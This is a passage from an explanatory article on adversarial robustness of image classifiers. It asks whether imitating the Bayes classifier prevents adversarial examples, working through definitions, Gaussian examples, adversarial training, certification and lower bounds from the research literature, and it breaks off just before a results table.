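# Approximating the Bayes Classifier as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples

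## What is the Bayes classifier, and why might imitating it prevent adversarial examples?

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, for instance a digit to a scan of handwriting. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled examples. They label ordinary photographs well, but someone trying to fool one can usually do so with a change too small to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports an extreme case, in which altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made the image network Inception v3 mislabel photographs.

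The Bayes classifier gives each input its most probable label under the true distribution of the data, and no rule has a lower error rate. Nobody can construct it for photographs, because their true distribution is unknown, but a model can approximate it more or less closely. A family of defences is based on the idea that a model close enough to the Bayes classifier would resist small changes to its input, or would change its label only when the changes also make people see a different class. Whether this is true depends heavily on how "close enough" is defined.

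### Perturbations and attackers

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an input, and researchers measure its size in three main ways. L0 is the number of changed pixels. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 on all three measures, while shifting 100 pixels by 0.1 each has an L0 size of 100, an L2 size of 1 and an L-infinity size of 0.1.

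Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. A size limit is a stand-in for "looks the same", and it assumes that changes below the limit do not alter the true class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption openly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. But it can fail, and in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) reproduce handwritten digits and small photographs in which a perturbation of limited size did change what the picture shows. They argue that a classifier should not be penalised for changing its label in those cases.

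Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attackers, following the old cryptographic principle that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

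An attacker who has the model itself usually uses projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient, which is how the model's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the size limit, the attacker brings it back within the limit. The attacker then repeats these steps.

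### The definitions

Take two labels, 0 and 1. The label probability at an input x is

η(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

the probability that an input which looks exactly like x has the label 1. The Bayes classifier g follows from it directly:

g(x) = 1 if η(x) ≥ 1/2, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

At each x this rule errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs. It is above zero whenever some inputs could belong to either class.

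None of this mentions an attacker. For that, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, supply the vocabulary. The robustness radius of a classifier f at x is the distance from x to the nearest point that f labels differently:

ρ(f, x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

No perturbation shorter than ρ(f, x) can change the label, whatever the method of attack. A large radius alone is worth little, because a classifier that answers 1 to everything has an infinite radius everywhere. Wang and colleagues therefore define astuteness, which demands a correct label as well:

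Ast(f, r) = P( ρ(f, x) ≥ r and f(x) = y ).

Astuteness is the share of inputs that f labels correctly and that have a robustness radius of at least r. Many papers call it robust accuracy.

A set of labelled points is r-separated if any two points with different labels are more than r apart. Separation makes robustness possible because balls of radius r around points of different classes do not overlap if the points are more than 2r apart. A classifier can then give every point in a ball the label of its centre. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a classifier with astuteness 1 exists for data with enough separation. It also shows that the distances between classes in four image datasets are much larger than the size of the perturbations that attackers typically use.

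### An example on a line

Suppose that each input is a single number. Two classes are equally likely. Inputs of class 1 follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and inputs of class 0 follow one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives a ratio of e^(2x), and hence

η(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

This passes 1/2 at x = 0, so the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 when x > 0 and class 0 when x < 0. It labels an input of class 1 correctly when the input falls above 0, which happens with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, the probability is the same for class 0. The Bayes error is the remaining 15.9%, which no amount of data or computing power will reduce. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) depicts the Bayes error as the overlap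 of two such curves.

The robustness radius at x is the distance from x to the cut, |x|. An input of class 1 counts towards astuteness at r = 0.5 only if x ≥ 0.5, which has probability Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. This is 15 points below the accuracy because inputs that the Bayes classifier labels correctly don't count if they are within 0.5 of the cut. Astuteness falls to 50% at r = 1 and 15.9% at r = 2.

### The argument for the defence

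The case for imitating the Bayes classifier comes down to four premises.

1. A small perturbation leaves the true class probabilities nearly unchanged.
2. The Bayes classifier follows those probabilities and nothing else.
3. So a small perturbation does not fool the Bayes classifier.
4. Nor does it fool a model that closely approximates the Bayes classifier.

On the line, η rises by at most 1/2 per unit, so a shift of 0.1 changes it by at most 0.05. Pushing an input at x = 2 towards the cut by 0.5 only lowers η from 0.98 to 0.95. The same push lowers η from 0.62 to 0.38 for an input at x = 0.25 and flips its label, but that label was already uncertain. How far premises 1 to 3 hold in general depends on how much of the data lies where η is close to 1/2.

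Suggala and colleagues give the closest formal version of this argument. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if it changes the label from a model that was correct before, but not the label from a reference classifier, which for photographs would be human vision. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, then every classifier that minimises ordinary error plus any non-negative multiple of adversarial error is also a Bayes classifier. They conclude that if the Bayes classifier is also unique, ordinary training is enough for robustness.

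This result is partly true by definition, because the Bayes classifier also sets the standard for which answers count as correct. The theorem also concerns exact minimisers, chosen from all possible functions using the true distribution, and no one trains a model under those conditions. Suggala and colleagues themselves argue that adversarial training, which prepares a model for attacks during training, is still necessary.

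### Close on average, close everywhere

Premise 4 is the weak point. Training lowers the average loss over examples, and testing measures the average error rate, but an attacker can choose the worst input within reach.

Two imperfect copies of the Bayes classifier on the line can have the same accuracy on ordinary data but very different astuteness. The first has its cut at 0.1 instead of 0, which gives it an accuracy of 84.0% and an astuteness of 69.1% at r = 0.5. The second has its cut in the right place but gives the wrong label on strips 0.001 wide, centred at every multiple of 0.5. The strips cover so little of the line that its accuracy is also 84.0%, but every input lies within 0.25 of a strip, so its astuteness at r = 0.5 is zero.

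The strips could even shrink to single points, in which case accuracy would equal that of the Bayes classifier but astuteness would still be zero. Frank (2024) starts from this discrepancy in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. Two classifiers that differ only on a set of probability zero have the same ordinary error, but their error under attack can differ. The standard definition of when two robust classifiers are equivalent ignores such sets, so she proposes a new one.

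Adversarial examples can also arise outside the data, because the usual definition fixes the Bayes classifier only where inputs occur, and a photograph with an attacker's noise on it is not one that any camera took. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) give an example in which all the data lie on a straight segment in a space of several dimensions, and the true class depends on which side of the midpoint an input falls. A flat boundary through the midpoint can be tilted until it runs almost along the segment and still keep every data point on its proper side. The error is then zero, so the classifier is a Bayes classifier by the usual definition. But with a tilt of 0.01, an input at distance 1 from the midpoint changes its label after a step of little more than 0.01 off the segment, although any input that truly belongs to the other class is at least 1 away.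 Petersen and Zech find that a Bayes classifier is sure to have no adversarial examples only if every point in the space either belongs to the data or is nonsense to a human judge.

Premise 4 does hold under a stronger kind of closeness. Suppose a model estimates η to within some margin Δ at every point of the ball of radius r around x, and η stays on one side of 1/2 by more than Δ throughout the ball. The model then gives the Bayes label everywhere in the ball, so no perturbation shorter than r changes its prediction. The condition has to hold at every point near the data, including points where data never fall, and sampling cannot confirm it. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system that fails once in a billion random trials, which has just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million.

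Measured accuracy has been much lower under attack than without an attacker. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Frank cites over 99% accuracy without an attacker and 71% for a leading robust model under L-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

### Two ways to approximate it

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier is one way to approximate the Bayes classifier. It stores the training set, finds the k stored examples closest to a new input, and gives the label that most of them have. The share of 1s among these neighbours estimates η(x), so the majority vote imitates the Bayes rule directly. Unlike a neural network, the classifier has no layers or weights to train by gradient, and it predicts from the stored data itself. Wang and colleagues worked out when the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers approaches that of the Bayes classifier. They chose these classifiers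 as a standard non-parametric method, in contrast to parametric methods such as neural networks. A theorem about nearest-neighbour classifiers does not guarantee the same result for a network trained on the same data.

The other way is to model each class. A generative classifier learns how inputs of each class are distributed, p(x | y), and how common each class is, p(y). It then turns these into label probabilities by Bayes' rule:

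P(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y). If the learned distributions were the true ones, this would be the Bayes classifier. In the example on the line, someone who estimated the class means as +1.1 and −0.9 and knew the rest would put the cut at 0.1, which gives the harmless copy described above. The model of each class can be a neural network. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained one for each handwritten digit. Most image classifiers are instead discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of the label given the input directly, without modelling what inputs of each class look like.

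### Adversarial training

The main rival to both approaches makes no attempt to estimate η. Adversarial training shows a network adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations. For each training example, projected gradient descent searches S for a perturbation δ that makes the loss large. The training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss at the perturbed input, and the cycle repeats against the updated network. Training thus takes account of the neighbourhood of each example as well as the example itself, which is the part that ordinary training leaves out. In 2017 the resulting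 networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 46% on CIFAR-10. The designer has to choose S in advance, though, and training on L-infinity perturbations alone gives only limited protection against perturbations of other kinds.

### Attacks, certificates and hidden gradients

When someone claims that a new model is robust, we usually can't compute its astuteness exactly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard for networks in general, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Two kinds of partial evidence can still narrow the answer, one by giving an upper bound on astuteness and the other by giving a lower bound.

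If an attacker fools the model at x with a perturbation of size 0.3, the robustness radius at x is at most 0.3. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better attack may exist. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. Early evidence of robustness can be very wrong, as it was for defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the graded outputs of a first. Initial tests suggested that this method cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

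A certificate proves that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label. That size is a lower bound on the true radius, the distance from the input to the nearest point where the label changes. For a classifier with a flat boundary w·x + b = 0, the proof is short because the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. For large networks, practical certificates are conservative. They may give a radius smaller than the true one, or no guarantee at all, even at points where the model is robust.

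Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a certificate that works for any classifier. Their method adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and answers with the label the classifier returns most often. If the classifier returns that label with probability p, above one half, no perturbation of L2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. In the example on the line, this formula gives exactly |x|, the true robustness radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their models had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. A model's true astuteness lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far.

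Attacks that follow gradients can also fail for a reason unrelated to robustness. Suppose the Bayes classifier on the line outputs only its final answer, 0 or 1, instead of the probability η(x). The output is then flat everywhere except for a jump at 0, so its gradient is zero at almost every input and an attacker can't use it to decide which way to move. The same adversarial examples still exist, because the decision boundary hasn't changed.

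Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this effect in nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR, and found that seven depended on it. Some contained steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness that made the gradient erratic, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. When a defence contained steps without a gradient, for example, they ran it unchanged and replaced those steps with a smooth approximation only when computing the direction of attack. They found no hidden gradients in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

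They also list symptoms of the problem. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, or a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. An attack may also fail on some inputs even when it can change them without limit, which real robustness could not explain.

Models that imitate the Bayes classifier are prone to this because of how they are designed. A nearest-neighbour vote is a step function that stays constant until one neighbour replaces another, and the digit classifier of Schott and colleagues runs a separate search for each input before classifying it. Testing either model requires an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Schott and colleagues therefore added attacks that need no gradient and one that exploits the structure of their model, but they acknowledged that more effective attacks might exist.

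## Is the Bayes classifier itself robust?

The Bayes classifier is robust for some data distributions and fragile for others, and its error rate does not indicate which. It can be almost always correct and still change its label after a tiny perturbation of the input, or err on 30% of inputs and still keep its label under a large one.

### A small but precise feature

We can add a second feature to the example on the line, in which the two classes have means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. Within each class, the new feature is independent of the first and normally distributed, with mean +0.05 in class 1, mean −0.05 in class 0, and standard deviation 0.01 in both. The class means are only 0.1 apart on this feature, but that is ten standard deviations.

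For two normal distributions with means +m and −m and standard deviation s, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at x is 2mx/s². This comes to 2x₁ for the first feature and 1000x₂ for the second. The Bayes classifier adds the two and predicts class 1 when the sum is positive, or equivalently when

x₁ + 500x₂ > 0.

In class 1 the left-hand side has mean 1 + 25 = 26 and variance 1 + 500² × 0.01² = 26. It falls below zero with probability Φ(−26/√26) = Φ(−5.10), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The Bayes classifier now errs in about two cases in ten million, compared with 15.9% of cases when it used the first feature alone.

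The L2 distance from an input to the boundary is |x₁ + 500x₂| / √(1 + 500²). At the mean of class 1 this is 26/500 = 0.052, and the L-infinity distance, 26/501, is the same to three decimals. A perturbation of about 0.052, a twentieth of the standard deviation of the first feature, is therefore enough to change the prediction at the mean. To withstand every perturbation smaller than 0.1, an input of class 1 needs x₁ + 500x₂ to be at least 50, which is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. About one input in a million meets this condition, so the astuteness of the Bayes classifier at r = 0.1 is almost zero. A rule that ignores the second feature and predicts class 1 when x₁ > 0 has an accuracy of only 84.1%, but its astuteness at r = 0.1 is Φ(0.9) = 81.6%.

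The first premise of the argument for imitating the Bayes classifier is that a small perturbation leaves the class probabilities nearly unchanged. That premise fails here because η rises by up to 250 per unit along the second feature, whereas it rose by at most 1/2 per unit on the line.

In an example from Suggala and colleagues, by contrast, a Bayes classifier is robust to perturbations shorter than 1. Inputs are spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, one centred at (−2, 0) and the other at (2, 0). An input has the label 1 with probability 0.7 if it is in the right-hand square and 0.3 if it is in the left-hand square. One Bayes classifier predicts 1 to the right of the vertical line midway between the squares and the other label to the left, with an error of 30%. No input lies within 1 of this line, so perturbations shorter than 1 cannot change the classifier's predictions,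 and its astuteness stays at 70%.

### Thin classes and broad ones

Such calculations are impossible for photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made realistic images whose distribution they knew. They fitted a separate model to each of two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. Each model was a mixture of factor analysers, which covers the curved set of images in a class with many flat patches. Each patch is a normal distribution that is wide in a few directions (ten for faces, six for digits) and has a little noise in the others. They then replaced the real images with new ones drawn from the two models. Since the models are the true distribution of the new images, comparing an image's likelihood under each model gives the exact Bayes classifier.

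They built 15 such datasets, 12 from CelebA's celebrity photographs and three from pairs of MNIST digits. The Bayes classifier was right on nearly 100% of the images in each. The generated images are somewhat blurred but close enough to real ones that networks trained on them scored only about 5 points lower on real faces than networks trained on real faces.

Richardson and Weiss proved one condition under which the Bayes classifier is robust and another under which it is fragile. The first requires all patches to have the same noise and the same spread along their wide directions. If d is the smallest distance between patches of different classes, then as the noise shrinks to zero, the Bayes classifier comes to withstand any L2 perturbation shorter than d/2 at almost every input. In this limit, it picks the class with the nearest patch. An image starts almost on a patch of its own class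 and at least d from the other class, and a perturbation changes each distance by at most its own length, so the image stays closer to its own class. The proof also assumes that the patches within a class are well separated and that the perturbation does not carry an image from one patch to another.

The two-feature example nearly fits this theorem. Each class is a thin strip along the first feature, and the strips are 0.1 apart. Half that gap is 0.05, close to the 0.052 found above. Symmetry between the classes therefore guarantees robustness only up to half the gap, which may be tiny.

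The Bayes classifier is fragile on inputs from a class that is much thinner than the other in some direction. Suppose that class 1 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and class 0 one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two densities are equal at about ±0.03, and beyond those points class 0 is more likely. Any input of class 1 that the Bayes classifier labels correctly is therefore within about 0.03 of the boundary. Richardson and Weiss proved more generally that if one normal distribution becomes arbitrarily thin in some direction while the other has some spread in every direction, almost every input from the thin one comes arbitrarily close to the boundary. If the classes are mixtures of normal distributions and every component of each class has such a counterpart in the other, almost all inputs are fragile. A similar result holds for features with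 discrete values if one feature almost always has the same value in class 1, while class 0 allows every combination of values.

None of these results depends on the number of dimensions, so high dimensionality alone does not make the Bayes classifier fragile. Richardson and Weiss illustrated this with two fixed face images plus noise, in a space of 49,152 dimensions. Fooling the Bayes classifier still took large changes that altered the face.

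They tested the conditions by making two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, every patch had noise of standard deviation 0.01. In the asymmetric version, they also gave each class one broad component with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred near the average image. A small step then takes an image off the thin patches of its own class and into a region where the broad components decide the label. They attacked the Bayes classifier by following the gradient of the likelihoods until the label changed, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and measured the average L2 size of the successful perturbations.

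| Classes | Symmetric data | Asymmetric data |
|---|---|---|
| Male / female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling / not smiling | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Digits 0 / 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

For the faces, perturbations with an average size below 1.5 were almost invisible, while those of about 3 changed the picture noticeably. An attack can only overestimate the robustness radius, but the symmetric results agree with the theory. Male and female images lay on average 6.2 from the nearest patch of the other class, and half of that distance, 3.1, is close to the perturbation size of about 3.

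These experiments show that both kinds of distribution can produce plausible faces, but not which kind real photographs follow, because Richardson and Weiss added the broad components by hand. They acknowledge that real data may contain such asymmetries, and conclude that even a generative classifier with the true model of each class can be arbitrarily fragile. A trained model can also be fragile when the Bayes classifier is robust, as were the convolutional networks they trained on the symmetric images.

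### Whose label counts as correct

Whether 0.052 is a successful attack in the two-feature example depends on what the right answer is after the push. In the definition of Suggala and colleagues, the reference classifier g settles this. A perturbation δ within the size limit is adversarial for a classifier f only if

f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

If f is g itself, the last two conditions contradict each other, so the reference classifier has no adversarial examples, whatever the distribution and however large the perturbation. The Bayes classifier is therefore robust by definition when it is the reference.

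The choice of reference can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In the two-feature example, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, the Bayes classifier has an adversarial error of zero when it is itself the reference. Against the same reference, the rule that uses only the first feature has an error of 2.5%, from inputs within 0.1 of its threshold. If the reference is instead a person who cannot see the second feature and judges by the first, the Bayes classifier agrees with the person on 84% of inputs, and an attacker can flip its answer on nearly all of those inputs without changing the person's.

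Suggala and colleagues justify using the Bayes classifier by noting that people supply the labels in many tasks, which makes human judgement both the optimal rule and the reference for robustness. This is reasonable when the label means "what people see in the picture", but less so when it records a fact about the world. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* includes a picture that looks like a cat but might show the back of a dog. If the labels recorded which animal was really there, a model could learn to predict them better than people do, possibly from cues that people do not notice. Suggala and colleagues accept that the trade-off returns when the reference is not a Bayes classifier. The more weight training then gives to adversarial error, the further the best classifier moves from the Bayes classifier towards the reference.

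They also worked out when the usual definition of adversarial error, which counts every change of label within the limit against the classifier, still leads to a Bayes classifier. Suppose some Bayes classifier satisfies a margin condition, meaning that the probability of drawing an input within r of a change in its label is zero. Then every classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a multiple of adversarial error is a Bayes classifier. If no Bayes classifier satisfies the condition, this fails once the weight on adversarial error is large enough. The two squares satisfy the condition for r up to 1, and linear classifiers that Suggala and colleagues trained on 100,000 points from them kept the minimum error of 30% over that range. For larger r, the error could rise.

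Whether photographs satisfy the margin condition is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and colleagues in which the condition failed on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity perturbations larger than 0.1, about three times the 8/255 common in tests on that dataset. In 2018, Suggala and colleagues considered it unclear whether the condition held at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use.

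### Where there are no data

Petersen and Zech's classifier with the tilted boundary was a Bayes classifier, but an attacker could fool it by moving inputs to where no data fall. Bayes' rule calculates the probability of a label by dividing by p(x), the density of inputs at x. Where p(x) is zero, that probability is 0/0, which is undefined, so a Bayes classifier can assign any label there.

Petersen and Zech handle the gap by separating the Bayes classifier from a "ground truth", which is how a person would label any input. The ground truth covers photographs with an attacker's noise added and has a third label for nonsense, such as pure static, so accuracy on the data tests only part of it. They also note that a classifier can make mistakes on the data and still have no adversarial examples of a given size, if the regions where it errs are far enough from those where it is right.

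Suggala and colleagues prove that training can pick a vulnerable Bayes classifier from the many available. In their example, the data vary in only k of d coordinates and are zero in the others. Gradient descent on a linear classifier leaves the weights on these unused coordinates at their random starting values, because a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on the loss. The trained classifier reaches the lowest possible error, but an attacker can fool it by shifting every unused coordinate slightly in the direction of its weight. With high probability, L-infinity perturbations of size 2‖w*‖²/√(d − k), where w* is the mean of class 1, succeed on at least 95% of inputs. This size halves when the number of unused coordinates quadruples.

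Adding a little noise in every direction would remove the gap, since every point would have positive density under both classes. But the label far from the data would depend on the assumed noise. With equal noise in the two classes, the classifier assigns an input to the nearer class, which is the symmetric case of Richardson and Weiss. With unequal noise, an input has to move only a short distance from the less noisy class before the classifier assigns it to the noisier one. Two models that describe the data almost equally well could therefore produce Bayes classifiers with very different robustness.

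### Limits that bind every classifier

If the Bayes classifier is fragile on some data, another rule may do better, as the first-feature rule did. The size of the improvement depends on how often the classes come close together. If an input of class 1 and an input of class 0 are at most 2r apart, some point lies within r of both, and an attacker can move either input there. The classifier has to give that point one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two inputs when they are moved there.

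Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this observation into an exact limit for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. Here a pair of inputs, one from each class, costs 0 if they are at most 2r apart and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost of matching the two classes, the lowest error that any classifier can have under attack is

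(1 − C) / 2.

If the classes are more than 2r apart everywhere, C = 1 and an error of zero is possible. If every input has a partner, C = 0 and no classifier does better than guessing. The theorem holds for distributions of any shape, and some classifier always reaches the limit. On the line with r = 0.5, the lowest possible error is 30.9%, so the Bayes classifier, whose astuteness is 69.1%, is already optimal.

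For a finite set of images, the calculation is a matching problem. Suppose there are 2,000 images of each class, and 400 pairs, each with one image from each class and no image used twice, are at most 2r apart. Every classifier then errs under attack on at least 400 of the 4,000 images, or 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Under L-infinity attacks, the classes were too well separated for the limits on accuracy to be informative. Under L2 attacks, the adversarially trained networks of 2019 fell short of the limit, and the gap widened as the perturbations grew. Their training stopped working at L2 sizes above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But the perturbation needed to reduce the limit to the level of guessing was much larger on CIFAR-10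 than on the other two, so closer classes do not explain the networks' weakness on CIFAR-10, at least in those samples.

Those samples probably make the task look easier than it is. The best classifier for 4,000 images can fit exactly those images, so the minimum error on a sample is on average no higher than the minimum for the distribution. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Elvis Dohmatob extends the approach and derives further lower bounds from optimal transport, some of which use the high-dimensional geometry of each class. He concludes that ordinary training on adversarially altered data is a better aim than adversarial training on normal data.

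His earlier *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) considers classifiers that make some mistakes without an attacker. It proves that on a rich set of distributions none of them withstands even modest perturbations, comparable to the natural noise in the data, because in many high-dimensional distributions almost every point is close to any region that has some probability. If a class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and a classifier errs on 1% of it, then at least 99% of the class lies within 4.7σ of the region of errors, whatever that region's shape. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the noise on a typical input has a length of 28σ, about six times that distance.

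This is consistent with Richardson and Weiss. If the centres of two such classes are 20σ apart, the Bayes error is around 10⁻²³, and a region with so little probability can be 10σ from most inputs. The theorem becomes restrictive when a classifier has an appreciable error rate and the distribution has the required concentration. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that bounds of this type are calculated from a given ordinary error and give no information below a critical perturbation size. Their own limit can rule out robustness even when some classifier has no ordinary error.

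*Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the same concentration for images that come from a generator, a function that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. Suppose that the numbers are normally distributed and that the generator is smooth, so that moving the vector by one unit changes the image by at most L. If a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the images, then at least a fraction 2Φ(t) − 1 of the images lie within a distance Lt of an image with the other label. For t = 2 this fraction is 95%.

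The bound holds for any classifier, including a person. If L is small, most images must therefore be close to one that people would label differently. If they are not, L must be large, and the bound then allows considerable robustness. The bound also assumes a single continuous generator. This assumption excludes classes with an empty gap between them, because such a generator always produces intermediate images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found gaps between the classes in all four image datasets it examined. An estimate of L from a trained generator describes that generator's images, and real photographs may differ.

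A third group of limits is derived from the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* puts the highest possible certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 67.49%. Certified training had raised the accuracy achieved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the limit is correct, that left little room for improvement. The limit falls as the perturbations grow.

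The theory behind this number defines robustness more strictly than astuteness. A classifier must be right about every label that an input or its neighbours could have. No single answer can do this where the label is uncertain, so every uncertain input counts as not robust. In the two-squares example all inputs are uncertain, so the theorem puts the highest possible robustness at zero, although the cut between the squares has an astuteness of 70%. Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, who wrote the paper, acknowledge that certified accuracy as researchers measure it could exceed this limit.

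They therefore give a second formula for the usual measure. It blurs the data by moving each input a random distance within the size limit. It then counts as lost all blurred inputs within r of the blurred boundary, plus the others that the best classifier mislabels. For the two squares with r = 1, an eighth of the blurred inputs are too near the boundary and the best classifier mislabels 30% of the rest, which leaves 61%. The astuteness of the cut is 70%, so the formula as written is not an upper limit. It counts the perturbation twice, once by blurring the data towards the boundary and again by excluding the inputs near it.

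The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on an estimate of each class's density in 3,072 dimensions. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small hump of probability on each known image, and the width of the humps affects how much the classes appear to overlap. The 71% that Frank cites for a leading model under attack at 8/255 is already above 67.49%. That limit seems to be for a perturbation smaller than 8/255, since Zhang and Sun report that certified training at 8/255 can reduce accuracy by up to 60%. A stronger attack might still lower the 71%, but 67.49% is better read as a rough estimate than as an upper limit.

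*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement that lets a classifier fail on a small share of the perturbations around an input. It derives the best decision rule under this requirement and shows that the rule's error is at least the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller distance. Allowing rare failures therefore raises the limit on accuracy but does not remove it.

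### The r-optimal classifier

The classifier with the highest possible astuteness at radius r is called the r-optimal classifier, or the adversarial Bayes classifier:

f_r = the f that maximises P( ρ(f, x) ≥ r and f(x) = y ).

At r = 0 only the correct label matters, so the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier. At larger r the two can differ. Under the margin condition of Suggala and colleagues, the r-optimal classifier is also a Bayes classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the two also agree when two normal distributions have the same spread and the attacker's distance measure has the same shape as that spread. The line is the simplest example. Its cut at 0 is r-optimal for every r up to 1, where the astuteness falls to 50%. At r = 2 the Bayes classifier has an astuteness of 15.9%, while a rule that always outputs 1 still has 50%, the highest any classifier can achieve.

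When the shapes differ, the best classifier changes with r. For L-infinity attacks on normally distributed, independent features, the attacker can make any feature uninformative if its class means are within r of zero. In the two-feature example with r = 0.1, the attacker shifts the second feature by −0.05 for class 1 and +0.05 for class 0, which gives it the same distribution in both classes. The attacker also shifts the first feature by 0.1, which brings its means to +0.9 and −0.9, so the lowest possible error is 1 − Φ(0.9) = 18.4%. The first-feature rule has this error under attack, so it is r-optimal. Under L2 attacks, where the attacker must divide the perturbation between the features, the best astuteness is 81.9%, and the first-feature rule achieves 81.6%.

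The r-optimal classifier and the Bayes classifier disagree on 15.9% of inputs in this example, and they can disagree on more. If the first feature has means of +0.2 and −0.2 instead of +1 and −1, the first-feature rule is still r-optimal at r = 0.1 under L-infinity attacks, but its accuracy is only Φ(0.2) = 57.9% and its astuteness is 54.0%. The Bayes classifier is still right in almost every case because it uses the second feature, so the two disagree on 42% of inputs. With two equally common classes and a Bayes error near zero, they cannot disagree on much more than half of inputs. A rule that always gives the same label has an astuteness of 50%, so the r-optimal classifier must be right at least half the time.

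A model that approximates the Bayes classifier increasingly well therefore does not necessarily approach the most robust classifier. Some nearest-neighbour methods are designed to approximate the r-optimal classifier instead. This requires choosing r in advance and, on data like these, lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

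## Why do ordinary neural networks fall short of a robust Bayes classifier?

A network can't be expected to be robust if the Bayes classifier for its training data is fragile. But Richardson and Weiss also trained convolutional networks, the standard kind for images at the time, on their 15 symmetric datasets, whose Bayes classifiers withstand large perturbations. The networks labelled 98% to 100% of images correctly, but small perturbations fooled all of them.

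Richardson and Weiss trained two kinds of support vector machine on the same images. A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. In the linear kind the boundary is flat. The kind with a radial kernel gives an input x the score

s(x) = b + Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

and predicts the class from its sign. Each xᵢ is a stored training example, aᵢ is positive for one class and negative for the other, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. This boundary can curve around the data.

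The table gives the average L2 size of the successful perturbations, again with no size limit.

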